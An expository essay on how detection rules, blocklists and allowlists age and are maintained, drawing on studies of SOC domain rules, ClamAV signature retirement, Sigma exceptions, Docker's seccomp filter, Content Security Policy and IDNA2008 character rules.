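A plain list of domain names can still be useful after a few years, because attackers don't always change what is easy to change. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) found this in the records of a security operations centre, a company whose analysts watch other organisations' networks for intruders. The study followed two of the centre's customers, a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT company, for 390 days from June 2022. The centre had about 290,000 rules, which raised some 30 million alerts, and from these the analysts identified 42 incidents.

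Rules that named particular domains helped to detect 32 of the 42 incidents. Ten incidents were caught only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, including one that had gone more than nine years without an update. A team that had thrown out all rules that old would have missed those ten, about a quarter of the total. Rules less than a week old helped to detect seven incidents and were the only ones to catch four of them, so a team that was always a week late with its updates would have missed about a tenth of the incidents.

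Much of the domain lists' success came from where the sensors were placed. At the larger customer, over 90% of the traffic they recorded was DNS traffic, in which computers look up the address that belongs to a domain name. Rules that inspect the contents of other traffic had much less to check, so the figures don't show that domain lists beat other signatures. The sample of 42 incidents is also small, and some of the old rules describe general activity, such as scanning a network for weak points, so there is no particular reason for them to go out of date.

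Still, old rules caught ten incidents that newer ones missed. One of these old rules dates from 2014 and targets Zeus, a program that stole banking passwords. Zeus generates long series of random-looking domain names and tries them until it reaches one that its operators have registered. Most of the names don't exist, so the rule looks for repeated "no such domain" replies to names with a certain structure. During the study, it caught a different infection that worked in a similar way. The rule has stayed useful because its pattern describes behavior that other malware shares, even though its title names only Zeus.

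Plain lists of domains may stay useful because malware already on a computer can keep contacting the domains its author built into it, even after the operators have moved to new ones for later attacks. An old entry won't help against the newest attack, but it can still reveal an old infection.

### Retiring a signature

The same records show why people want to delete signatures. Excluding about 9,000 rules that the centre uses only as background information, just 791 of its rules raised an alert during the study, and more than 99% never matched anything.

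Rules that produce no matches still take time to check. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, measured scanning times for the antivirus program ClamAV, the network monitor Snort and the ad blocker in the Brave browser, and in all three the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rules. They also reviewed the updates to a large public set of Snort signatures from the end of 2007 to September 2016 and found far more additions than removals.

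Maintainers have a good reason to hesitate before deleting a signature that has stopped matching. Attackers may have lost interest for reasons of their own, in which case the signature is no longer needed, or they may have given up because it works, in which case deleting it encourages them to return. In the terms used earlier, the maintainer can't tell drift from reaction by counting matches. Katz and Livshits propose a compromise in which a program applies such a signature only part of the time and returns to full use if the attack reappears. In a simulation based on about nine years of Snort signatures, this removed about 20% of the false alarms but missed a moderate number of attacks.

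ClamAV has since taken the more drastic step of retiring signatures that had produced no useful matches over a long period, in its own data and its partners'. ClamAV (2025) announced the decision in November, explaining that the signature set had grown "without bound" since 2002 and that the cost of distributing it had become a problem. In December, ClamAV reported that the main signature file had shrunk by nearly half and the daily file by nearly two thirds.

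The maintainers keep checking how often the retired signatures would match, and promise to restore any that become useful again. This makes retirement much safer, because an old attack that returns will show up in their data even though users no longer have the signature. A single company couldn't easily do the same. ClamAV's data come from many sources, so a signature that matches nothing there is probably no longer needed. If a rule matches nothing on two networks for a year, those networks may just not have had an intruder yet. Update lag remains a problem for ClamAV's users, who are exposed from the time an old attack returns until its signature is restored.

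### Wider coverage or fewer alarms

Most maintainers of Sigma rules edit them rather than deleting them or leaving them alone. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) reconstructs the histories of 4,204 Sigma rules and 2,655 rules from the software company Splunk over nine years. In both collections, the logic of about 56% of the rules was revised at least once, not counting changes to formatting or descriptions. Among Sigma rules with at least three years of history, 30% were edited more than two years after they were created.

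Long and Evans used GPT-5, a language model, to compare each pair of successive versions and classify the edit as widening coverage, reducing false alarms or doing both. Of the Sigma revisions, 41.3% widened coverage, 30.2% reduced false alarms and 12.0% did both. The rest were unclear.

Of the Sigma rules with revised logic, 29.8% had some revisions that widened coverage and others that cut false alarms. Among rules with at least two revisions that the model could classify, 27.6% switched between the two kinds at least twice, and 58.4% of these were still going back and forth when the study ended. When a revision to reduce false alarms followed one that widened coverage, the median gap was 44 days. This is consistent with a maintainer extending a rule, users complaining about false alarms, and the maintainer narrowing it again.

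However, the model had only the text of the rules, not the alerts they produced. Long and Evans checked that its answers were consistent with each other and with a separate program that compared the rules' structure. These checks are good evidence that the model identified the right changes, but weaker evidence that it was right about why the maintainers made them.

Maintainers can switch a rule back and forth without being careless, as one Splunk rule shows. The rule detects an intruder creating a new user account and giving it administrator rights, which leaves two records in the log. One version groups records that occur close together and raises an alert even if only one of the two is present. The other requires both, so it catches less but raises fewer alerts. The maintainers switched between the versions repeatedly, and about 13 months after one of these switches they tried combining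 them. Long and Evans suggest splitting such a rule in two, so that analysts can handle the broad alerts and the reliable ones separately.

### How exceptions accumulate

Exceptions, by contrast, mostly accumulated. In the same 8,234 revisions of Sigma rules, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that maintainers had added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for every removal. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed, 481 ended up with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. The number of exceptions per ten rules rose from less than one in the early years to almost six by 2026.

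One typical rule is meant to detect intruders who delete or disable important scheduled tasks in Windows, such as those of Defender, the built-in antivirus program. Defender upgrades remove and restore its tasks, so every upgrade set off an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exception for these upgrades, with a comment explaining why. The exception was sensible, but it has no end date, and the rule doesn't indicate when to review it.

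Exceptions last a long time. Averaging the lifetimes of only the removed exceptions would give the wrong answer because it leaves out those still in force. Long and Evans report that maintainers who reversed a change to a Sigma rule did so after a median of 114.5 hours, but that figure excludes changes nobody reversed. To account for exceptions still in force, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when many patients are still alive. For each period, it calculates the share that survives among those still under observation, then multiplies the shares together.

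Suppose maintainers add 100 exceptions and remove two in the first month, so that 98% survive. Of the remaining 98, 50 are so recent that nobody has observed them for a second month. Maintainers remove one of the other 48 in that month. The estimated survival after two months is:

98/100 × 47/48 = 96%

Applied to 1,584 real exceptions, the method gives a survival rate of 89.9% after one year and 86.7% after three. Half of the removals came within six months, and hardly any came after about two years.

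### Why nobody removes them

When a rule becomes noisy, somebody wants it fixed that day, and an exception is quick, narrow and easy to justify. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were real attacks and 49% were correct matches with an innocent business explanation. The maintainer can rarely remove the harmless program that causes the alerts, because it belongs to someone else. Rewriting the rule more precisely takes time and may be impossible if the log doesn't distinguish the two cases. Lowering the severity leaves the same number of alerts, and deleting the rule removes its protection.

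Nobody has as strong a reason to remove an exception as to add one, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that nobody is responsible for removing exceptions, though someone is responsible for adding them. To remove one safely, a maintainer would have to find out why it was added, whether the software still behaves the same way, and whether anyone now relies on the alerts being suppressed. If the removal is a mistake, users will complain about false alarms. If the exception stays and hides an attack, no alert appears, so nobody complains.

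According to the study, this may also explain why removals stop after the first year or two. Analysts normally review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exception suppresses the alerts that would prompt a review. The explanation fits the timing, but it remains a hypothesis because the study didn't observe maintainers at work. ClamAV's maintainers can see what a retired signature would have matched, whereas Sigma's maintainers depend on users' reports of unwanted alerts.

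One rule detects the loading of a Windows component called vss_ps.dll, which is used by backup software and also by ransomware just before it encrypts a victim's files. Over the years the rule has collected 27 exceptions, of which 24 are still in force and the other three were only respelled. One of the broadest exceptions covers the standard folder for installed programs. According to a comment beside it, users should replace it with the particular programs they run, but the placeholder has stayed unchanged for three and a half years.

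Many commercial and free security products use rules from the Sigma collection, so every organisation that uses the rule unedited gets the placeholder too. It also gets any exception that one contributor needed for one company's software, which leaves a gap in detection even on networks where nobody ever installed that software.

### Whether the exceptions are a problem

An old exception can still be correct. Defender still upgrades itself, so the exception for its upgrades is still needed. The 86.7% is the share of exceptions that nobody removed, and nobody knows what share should have been removed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran acknowledge that they can't tell from a rule's text whether an exception is wrong, because that depends on what runs on each network.

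The count is also approximate. A program found the additions by comparing successive versions of each rule. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and 48 of the 58 additions that could be judged were genuine. At that rate, about 1,360 of the 1,642 would be genuine. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran still regard their ratio as a minimum, because the program misses some additions, such as a broad exception that replaces several narrow ones, and counts some respellings as removals.

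But their method can also err in the other direction. Long and Evans describe a Sigma rule that looks for sensitive Windows programs running under a false name. Each time the maintainers add a program to the rule's watch list, they also have to add an exception for the program's proper name. The test in the exclusions study counts the conditions in a rule but not the entries in its watch list, so it would record such a revision as a new exception with no gain in coverage, even though the rule covers more than before.

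Another of the study's conclusions needs more data. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran expected maintainers to be more careful with a rule that is the only one covering a particular attack technique. They found no significant difference in how long exceptions lasted, and concluded that nobody weighs the consequences. But only 71 exceptions belonged to such rules, and maintainers had removed eight of them (11%), compared with 175 of 1,268 (14%) for the other rules. With so few removals, they could have missed even a fairly large difference.

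Exceptions seem to accumulate faster than anyone reviews them. The median rule was 492 days old when it received an exception, so exceptions are still being added long after a rule's early tuning. Harmless software changes as well as malware, and each new backup program or updater can set off an old rule. The exceptions form a small allowlist inside the rule, and this list goes out of date like any other. A program may disappear while its exception remains, and the exception can then help only an attacker whose activity matches it.

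Reviewing thousands of exceptions one by one is hardly realistic. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose starting with those that are broad and easy for an outsider to meet, which make up 12.3% of the exceptions based on a file's name or location. Another 18.4% are narrow and hard to meet, and can be left alone. They also suggest giving exceptions an expiry or review date.

### Renaming a category in the ATT&CK catalogue

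Security teams also rely on labels to know which attacks their rules cover. Most use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. It divides attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Every entry has a name and an identifier, so the tactic of avoiding detection, for example, was called Defense Evasion (TA0005). The labels don't affect what a rule matches, but a wrong label may lead a team to believe it has a gap in coverage where it has none, or to overlook a real one.

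On 28 April 2026, version 19 of the catalogue split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Sigma rules refer to tactics by name, so every "defense-evasion" label became out of date, and the maintainers relabelled the whole collection the next day. The rules refer to techniques by identifier, which stays the same when MITRE only changes a technique's name. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had used technique identifiers to measure coverage for this reason. A count based on tactic names would no longer have been valid after the change.

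Identifiers offer less protection when a category is split or merged. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, explains that after ATT&CK split Defense Evasion, Stealth took over the old identifier, TA0005, and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. A reference to TA0005 still works but now has a narrower meaning, and no error message warns the user of the change. Each stored alert keeps the label it had when the rule raised it, so a search for TA0005 can return old alerts about Defense Evasion mixed with new ones about Stealth, and it won't find new alerts about Defense Impairment.

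MITRE handled the technique called Impair Defenses, T1562, differently. It withdrew the identifier, merged the technique and two of its subdivisions into a new entry, T1685, and gave the remaining subdivisions new identifiers. This broke references to T1562, but Elastic's software can flag every rule that still contains the old identifier, and the user can look up the replacement. Splitting a category and reusing its identifier takes less work at first but causes more confusion later.

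In MITRE's data, a revoked entry has a replacement, while a deprecated entry is out of use and has none. Both stay in the data, unlike a deleted entry. Keeping deprecated entries proved useful in October 2026, when MITRE released version 20 and brought back a deprecated mobile phone attack technique that had last appeared in version 11.

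## Allowlists: permitting only what is known

Word filters and most malware signatures are blocklists. Computer security specialists have recommended allowlists instead for decades. Allowlists also go out of date, but the first sign is often that something harmless stops working.

### The argument for denying by default

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the argument its classic form. (They credited the principle to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.) It has three premises:

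1. In a large system, the designers will fail to consider some items properly.
2. If the authors of an allowlist overlook an item, the system refuses it. This is safe, and somebody will soon notice.
3. If the authors of a blocklist overlook an item, the system allows it, and in normal use perhaps nobody will notice.

Since some omissions are unavoidable, designers should choose the default under which an omission is safe and easy to notice.

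The first premise is hard to dispute in a system that keeps growing. Linux, for example, has more than 300 system calls. These are requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do things such as open a file or start another program. Developers keep adding new calls, and nobody can assess them before they exist.

An episode from 2017 supports the third premise. A Linux feature called seccomp checks each system call a program makes against a filter. Kerrisk (2017), in *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes*, described a filter that stopped working on a computer with a new version of glibc, the library that makes system calls on behalf of most Linux programs. The library's developers had replaced the call "open" with a newer one, "openat". A commenter, sasha (2017), in *openat() was available before*, objected that the library had not caused the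 problem, because the filter blocked "open" but not "openat", which any program could already have used. This gap came to light only because the library changed.

The second premise is weaker. A refusal may protect the system, but it isn't safe for people who depend on the program that stops working. Somebody may notice the failure without finding its cause. The premise also covers only items left off the list. If an allowlist includes an item that is dangerous or later becomes so, it fails as silently as a blocklist.

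### System calls that old lists did not include

Docker is software for running programs in containers, which are closed-off environments with their own files and settings. It applies a seccomp filter to every container unless the user overrides it. The filter blocks only about 44 of the 300 or more system calls, but because it is an allowlist, it also blocks any call added to Linux later.

As *seccomp unsafe at any speed* (2022) points out, upgrading a library can make a program use a new call even if the program itself hasn't changed. In 2021, for example, glibc's developers adopted clone3, a newer call for starting threads (strands of work that run in parallel within a program). Docker's list didn't include clone3, so programs that used the new library could no longer start threads inside containers.

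The developers of glibc had prepared for computers without clone3. The library proceeded as follows:

1. It tried clone3.
2. If it received the error ENOSYS, "function not implemented", it concluded that the kernel was too old and used the earlier call, clone.
3. If it received any other error, it treated the failure as final.

Docker's filter returned EPERM, "operation not permitted", so glibc never tried clone. Gravi and Berrangé (2021) describe this sequence in the note to Docker's fix, *seccomp: add support for "clone3" syscall in default policy*. Glibc reasonably treated EPERM as final, because the error can also mean that another security system has deliberately refused the request. The problem lay in Docker's filter, which returned the same error for calls its developers had rejected and for calls they had never considered.

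An earlier clash involving faccessat2, a call that checks whether a program may use a file, was harder to diagnose. In affected containers, a command that tested whether the temporary folder was readable wrongly reported that it wasn't. A wrong answer like this may cause trouble much later in another part of a program, so a refusal doesn't always produce a prompt and useful error message.

Aleksa Sarai (2021), in *seccomp*, called the EPERM default "a fairly significant mistake" and wrote a general fix for runc, the program Docker uses to start containers. Linux numbers its system calls roughly in order of introduction, so a call with a higher number than any on the list is probably newer than the list. The fixed filter returns ENOSYS for these calls. It still returns EPERM for unlisted calls with lower numbers, because the list's author presumably knew about them and left them out on purpose.

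The assumption can fail. During the review of the repair, another developer asked about a list that includes call 440 but doesn't mention call 439. The filter would treat 439 as rejected, even if the author had never heard of it. Docker's maintainers similarly changed the treatment of clone3 without deciding to, when they added calls with higher numbers to the list.

Docker therefore needed a separate repair for clone3. Its maintainers didn't want to allow the call outright, because clone3 keeps its options in a part of memory that the filter can't inspect. With the older clone, the filter can read the options and refuse the dangerous ones. The maintainers made the filter return ENOSYS for clone3 so that glibc would fall back on clone, and programs worked again.

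ENOSYS has a drawback too. A developer of APT, Debian's program for installing software, who posts as juliank (2017), in *The inherent fragility of seccomp()*, warned that programs which don't check errors properly may behave strangely after receiving it. Stopping the program at the blocked call makes the cause much easier to find. His proposal was to allow the calls known to be good, stop the program at any other call that existed when the author wrote the list, and return ENOSYS only for later ones. This separates rejection from ignorance, which an ordinary allowlist treats alike. (Text standards face a similar choice over characters that nobody has assigned yet.)

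The clashes have continued. In October 2025, Miller reported in *Bad system call* that clone3 was causing trouble for ntpsec, a program that sets computer clocks. ntpsec's own code doesn't use clone3, but glibc does. Earlier that year, kernel developers fixed a fault they had caused by turning part of uretprobe, a tracing tool, into a system call. Container filters didn't recognise the call, so programs running under them crashed when traced. According to *CVE-2025-21834 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the American government's database of software flaws, the developers exempted the call from every seccomp filter because they saw little point in making everyone allowlist a call that programs don't make directly. The exemption spared users that work, but anyone who wanted to block the call with seccomp no longer could.

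Docker's maintainers otherwise classify new calls one by one. Moby (2022), the open-source project behind Docker, allowed futex_waitv in all containers but mount_setattr only in those with administrator powers. Updates can take a long time: Docker later added the calls from kernel versions 5.17 to 6.7 in a single batch, when version 5.17 was almost two years old. Most programs don't need a new call straight away, so such a lag does little harm until a common library starts using one.

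### Listed items that gain powers

An entry can also become too permissive while its name stays the same. A Linux interface called io_uring lets a program submit requests to the kernel through a shared queue. A seccomp filter can check the calls that operate the queue, but it can't inspect the requests themselves. Allowing io_uring therefore allows every operation it supports, including those developers add later.

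A comment under LWN's *Operations restrictions for io_uring* (2020) noted that Docker's default list allowed io_uring, and that this might need another look as the interface gained features. In *Block io_uring in the Linux sandbox* (2024), alois31 blocked the whole interface in Lix, a tool that builds software inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach. No dangerous operation was known at the time, but nobody could promise that there would never be one. Docker now blocks io_uring too, because attackers could use flaws in it to break out of containers.

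The best-measured case of an allowlist comes from the web. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code into a page of a trusted website, and visitors' browsers run it as if it were the site's own. A website can limit the damage with a Content Security Policy, a set of instructions it sends with each page for the browser to enforce. Traditionally, the policy lists the hosts from which the page may load scripts. An online shop might list its own server, a company that counts visitors and another that supplies maps.

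In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues tested how well these lists worked. They extracted the policies from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages and merged identical ones, since more than 600,000 small shops on one platform shared a single policy. This left 26,011 distinct policies. They then checked each one for settings that cancelled its protection, and for listed hosts with either of two known weaknesses that would let an attacker run code despite the list.

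| Policies | Number | Allowed scripts written into the page | Listed an unsafe host | Ineffective for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 84.38% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced and aimed at scripts | 22,425 | 87.63% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Also free of obviously unsafe settings | 2,437 | 0% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

The study's headline figure of 95% is weak evidence about allowlists. Most of those policies contained a setting called "unsafe-inline", which permits any script written directly into the page, so they would have failed even with a perfect list of hosts. The last row is a better test because the owners of those sites had avoided the obvious mistakes, yet about four in ten had still listed an unsafe host. This is a minimum because the researchers looked for only two kinds of weakness.

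Long lists were the most likely to fail. Of the policies with 12 hosts, the median number, 94.8% were ineffective, while very short lists were usually safe. The risk grows with length because each added host may be unsafe. If each host has a 22% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a list of three hosts has a 53% chance of containing at least one unsafe host, and a list of twelve has a 95% chance.

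Real lists vary less than this because many include the same popular hosts. Of the 15 most commonly listed hosts, 14 were unsafe in at least some policies. But making a few popular hosts safe wouldn't have helped much. Weichselbaum and colleagues calculated that the ten worst hosts were enough to defeat 68% of all policies, and that if those ten became safe, the other hosts would still defeat 66%.

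The study is a snapshot, so it can't show how many hosts were safe when first listed, though some were surely unsafe from the start. The study does show how much a single entry permits. A shop that lists a host for one map script also trusts everything else the host serves, now and in the future. The company that runs the host may not know about the shop's policy, and it has no reason to change a feature that is harmless on its own site.

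### From trusted hosts to tokens

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google recommended replacing the list of hosts with a nonce, an unpredictable token that the website's server generates each time it sends a page. The server puts the nonce in the policy and attaches it to every script that the developers meant to include. The browser runs only scripts with the right nonce, which an attacker who inserts a script can't guess. This is a structural rule because it admits a script for having the nonce, wherever the script comes from.

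Many scripts load further scripts, which would have no token. The researchers therefore proposed a setting, "strict-dynamic", that extends a trusted script's permission to the scripts it loads.

Their own experience shows the difference in upkeep. In February 2015 they gave Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users, a policy based on trusted hosts. They had to make five major changes to it that year as the application and its libraries changed. The list grew to 15 long addresses, at least one of which was still unsafe. After switching to tokens, they had made no further changes when they published in October 2016. This was a short trial of one application by the people who proposed the method, but the result has a convincing explanation, which is that the token still works when a developer moves a script to another host.

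Tokens have weaknesses too. If an attacker can change the address a trusted script uses to load another script, "strict-dynamic" will allow the attacker's script, which a list of hosts might have blocked. A token must also be new each time a page is sent, but hundreds of websites have reused theirs, in some cases because a cache had stored the page.

Ten years later, many more websites have a policy, but most policies are still weak. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, based on daily visits to the million most popular sites, counted about 1,400 sites with a policy in 2016. By June 2026 there were 170,057, about a fifth of the sites that responded. Tokens appeared in 24.7% of the policies and "strict-dynamic" in 1.6%, while 46.8% still contained "unsafe-inline".

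The HTTP Archive's annual survey, the *Web Almanac* (2025), reports a similar level of adoption, 21.9%, up from 18.5% a year earlier. But it found "unsafe-inline" in 92% of policies, tokens in about 20% and "strict-dynamic" in about 10%. The "unsafe-inline" figure is probably higher mainly because the *Almanac* considered only policies with a rule about scripts, and many sites use a policy for other purposes. That can't explain why tokens were less common, so the two samples of websites must differ as well.

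The 92% also overstates the problem, because browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" when a policy has a token. Even if every policy with a token also contained "unsafe-inline", about 72% would still have "unsafe-inline" and no token. Fewer than 1% of script rules used tokens in 2016, so the recommendation has had some effect, though mostly on a minority of sites.

Google is the most prominent example. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* (2026) credits the company's move to these policies with reducing the share of its bug rewards that went to cross-site scripting from 30% in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. But Report URI sells services for managing such policies, and other security work or larger rewards for other kinds of bug could also have lowered the share.

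### Pressure to widen the list

People who run into a refusal often have a quicker way to remove it than asking for a new entry, such as the "unsafe-inline" setting. To do without that setting, a website's owner has to know every script written into every page, including those added by advertisers and other departments. Report URI considers it rational to keep the setting, since a wrong guess breaks the site. It recommends first running the policy in a mode that reports violations without blocking anything. This gives the owner the information that Saltzer and Schroeder expected refusals to provide, before any visitor is affected.

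Docker's users can switch off the whole filter with the option "unconfined". Krasikov tried this after Docker blocked io_uring, and asked in Docker's forum for a way to restore the interface. In *seccomp_profile*, osmith, a developer on a telecommunications project, instead copied Docker's entire 850-line list so that the next change could put the io_uring calls back. This keeps the rest of the protection, but the copy won't receive later corrections automatically.

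A hurried restriction can provoke the same response. In spring 2026, Docker reacted to a serious kernel flaw known as Copy Fail by blocking the vulnerable feature and an old networking call. Docker later admitted that blocking the call was too broad, because many 32-bit programs, including game server software, relied on it. A user soon posted a looser list in *Docker 29.4.2 breaks SteamCMD in AMP containers with CreateBoundSocket error + FIX*. The list made the game servers work again, but it also permitted the vulnerable feature.

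Moby's next release replaced the broad block with rules in two other Linux security systems, AppArmor and SELinux. These denied access to the vulnerable feature whichever call a program used to reach it, so the 32-bit programs could run without a looser list. The fix was again structural, this time based on the resource that a program touches. On computers with SELinux, an administrator had to turn on an option before the protection applied.

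Allowlists of commands for AI agents come under similar pressure, since each refusal interrupts somebody's work.

### Who does the upkeep: OpenBSD's pledge

OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, has used a different kind of allowlist since 2016. A program calls the pledge function to declare which broad classes of operation it will need from then on. A program that counts the words in a file might name "stdio", for basic input and output, and "rpath", for reading files. If it later tries to open a network connection, the kernel stops it. The program can give up classes as it runs, but it can't add any.

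The programmer never lists individual system calls. OpenBSD's maintainers keep a table in the kernel that assigns calls to classes, and they classify each new call when they add it. They also develop and release the kernel and the C library together. If they want the library to use a new call, they can update the table in the same release, so a program that has promised to use only "stdio" continues to work.

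Broad classes alone wouldn't achieve this. For APT's filter on Linux, juliank also sorted the calls into groups, such as reading directories and using network sockets, and included similar calls together. He still expected the filter to break when Linux gained a new call, because the groups were part of APT and its developers would have to update them. The kernel, glibc, Docker and APT have separate maintainers, and none of them can change all four at once. In July 2021, because of the clone3 problem, Weimer (2021) proposed in *RFC* that glibc temporarily stop using the call, which would have changed the library to suit other people's lists.

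| Design | Who keeps it up to date | Who suffers first if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's default list | Docker's maintainers | People whose programs fail in containers |
| APT's filter | APT's developers | People installing software |
| pledge | OpenBSD's maintainers | OpenBSD's own developers, when they test the new call |
| List of trusted hosts | Each website's owner | Visitors, if a script moves or a host becomes unsafe |
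| Token for each page | Each website's developers | The developer whose new script doesn't run |

With pledge and tokens, the people who make a change are usually the first to see it fail, and they can fix it themselves. In the other designs, the people affected by a failure can only complain or work around the list.

Pledge depends on each program's developer to use it, so it is of limited help for confining a stranger's program, which is a common reason for using a container. Its classes also grant more than most programs need. If OpenBSD's maintainers add a powerful call to "stdio", every program that has named the class gains that call without its developer choosing it. Users have to trust the maintainers to keep each class as harmless as its name suggests.

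### When an allowlist is practical

An allowlist works best when there are few legitimate items, because someone can examine each one properly and fewer entries might become dangerous later. If there are many, it helps to find a property they share, such as the token used for scripts, or to group them into classes that a competent maintainer looks after.

The items should also change slowly compared with the time it takes to approve a new one. Suppose a company's staff start using two new programs a month and keep each for four years, so that they need 96 programs at any time. If the company approves each request within three days, the allowlist wrongly blocks about 0.2% of those programs on average (three days divided by four years). If approval takes three months, it blocks six of the 96, or about 6%. Staff have just asked for these programs, so they will feel the delay more than you would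 expect from the percentage.

Finally, an allowlist needs someone to answer requests for new entries who knows enough to tell a harmless item from a dangerous one and has the authority to refuse. Otherwise people will switch the list off or copy a looser one from a forum. The same person has to look for entries to remove, since users are unlikely to ask for removals, just as they are with exceptions in malware signatures.

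## Rules by property: which characters a name may contain

The token that allows a script to run on a web page is a property that the website's own server assigns. For many other items, someone else already records useful properties that a rule can rely on. Internationalised domain names, which contain characters from outside the basic Latin alphabet, are the clearest example. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, based its 2003 rules for these names on tables of characters, and later replaced the tables with a calculation from the characters' properties.

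The choice of characters affects safety because people recognise websites and accounts by their names. If two names look identical but computers treat them as different, a criminal can register one to impersonate the owner of the other.

### Characters and their properties

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, a technical standard published by the Unicode Consortium, gives each character a number called a code point. The letter "a", for example, is U+0061. Unicode has 1,114,112 code points, and in version 12.0 about three quarters of them were unassigned, meaning they had no character yet. The Consortium publishes a major version roughly once a year, adding new letters, symbols and sometimes whole scripts.

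Unicode also records the properties of each character. One property, the general category, marks "a" as a lowercase letter, "7" as a decimal number and "?" as punctuation. The Consortium sets these properties when it adds a character, so a rule based on properties covers the new character immediately.

### From tables to a calculation

The 2003 rules, known as IDNA2003, used tables that gave the status of every code point in Unicode 3.2. They excluded a small number of characters and allowed the rest. Each new version of Unicode would have required new tables. *PRECIS Framework* (Saint-Andre and Blanchet, 2017) calls this dependence on version 3.2 the most significant problem with the old approach. Klensin and Fältström recall in *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA) Review for New Unicode Versions* that the tables were not the main reason for replacing IDNA2003.

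The new rules, IDNA2008, reversed the default, so that a name may contain only characters that the rules expressly include. They also replaced the tables with what Faltstrom (2010), in *The Unicode Code Points and Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)*, calls "a procedure, and not a table". (Faltstrom is Fältström; some IETF documents omit the accents.) The rules include lowercase letters as a category rather than one by one, so a lowercase letter that the Consortium adds next year will normally be valid without any change to the rules.

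A few characters don't fit the categories, so the IETF wrote a list of 41 exceptions. One is the German letter ß, which Germans need in names. The calculation would exclude it because software that removes the difference between capitals and small letters turns it into "ss". A second list, empty in 2010, lets the IETF preserve the old status of characters whose properties change later.

### Running a character through the rule

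RFC 8264, an IETF standard by Saint-Andre and Blanchet, extends the method to usernames, file names, passwords and other short texts. It defines a strict class for identifiers, such as usernames, and a permissive one for free-form text, such as passwords and nicknames. Software runs each character through a series of tests and stops at the first one it passes. The table groups consecutive tests that have the same result.

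| Test, in order | Identifiers | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| On the list of exceptions | As listed | As listed |
| On the list of characters with a preserved status | As listed | As listed |
| Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned |
| Basic Latin letter, digit or punctuation mark | Valid | Valid |
| Invisible joining character | Allowed in context | Allowed in context |
| Part of an old Korean syllable, control character or character that software may ignore | Disallowed | Disallowed |
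| Variant that Unicode can convert into another character | Disallowed | Valid |
| Ordinary letter, digit or accent | Valid | Valid |
| Unusual letter or number, space, symbol or other punctuation | Disallowed | Valid |
| Anything else | Disallowed | Disallowed |

The order of the tests matters. A double-width "A" from an East Asian font is a letter, but an earlier test classifies it as a variant of the ordinary "A", so it isn't allowed in a username. Joining characters are allowed only in certain contexts. Some scripts, including Persian and several Indian ones, can't be written properly without them, but elsewhere they would make two different names look identical.

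In 2018, Unicode 11.0 added capital letters for Georgian, which previously had only one form of each letter in general use. Suppose somebody includes the new capital An, U+1C90, in a username. On a computer that still has Unicode 10.0, the code point is on neither list but fails the third test because it is unassigned, so the software refuses the name. On a computer with Unicode 11.0, the character passes the third test. It isn't a basic Latin character, a joining character, a control character or a variant, but it is an ordinary letter, so the software accepts it without anyone having edited the rule for usernames.

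The rule for domain names is stricter and excludes the same letter. It first rules out any character that changes when software converts capitals to small letters, which includes the new capitals.

Software refuses both unassigned and disallowed characters, but the IETF made different promises about them. It told users of domain names that valid names would stay valid and invalid names would stay invalid, except those that were invalid only because they contained an unassigned code point. Docker's system call filter originally lacked this distinction between rejected and unknown items.

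The calculation has saved much upkeep. *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications 2008 (IDNA2008) and Unicode 12.0.0* (Fältström, 2022) reports the number of code points with each status in successive versions of Unicode. Between versions 6.0 and 12.0, the Consortium assigned 28,544 code points. The calculation made about 90% of them valid and disallowed the rest, and only one existing character changed status. Under the old method, someone would have had to prepare table entries for all 28,544.

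These numbers don't prove that every result was right, because apparently nobody checked for much of this period. In the IETF's *In-depth analysis of draft-faltstrom-unicode11-07*, a reviewer knew of no expert examination of the new characters in versions 8 to 11.

### A letter that broke an assumption

The experts examined the new characters in Unicode 7.0 and found a serious problem with one letter, U+08A1. It is the Arabic letter beh with a small mark, a hamza, above it. The Consortium added it for writing Fula, a West African language, but writers could already produce the same shape with two code points, one for beh and one for the hamza.

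Unicode offers two ways to write many characters. For example, "é" can be a single code point or an "e" followed by an accent. This is normally harmless because software normalises names before comparing them, which turns both versions into the same code points. IDNA2008 assumed that normalisation would do this for every character that can be written in two ways. It doesn't for U+08A1, so two names in the same script can look identical and still lead to different websites. The letter passed every test in the calculation because none of them checks for this.

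Klensin and Faltstrom (2017), in *IDNA Update for Unicode 7.0 and Later Versions*, discuss several remedies, each with drawbacks. Disallowing the new letter would be inconsistent, since older letters with the same fault would remain valid. Disallowing all such letters would invalidate names that people may already use. If the IETF did nothing, it would accept names that look the same but don't match. The most drastic proposal was for the IETF to develop its own form of normalisation.

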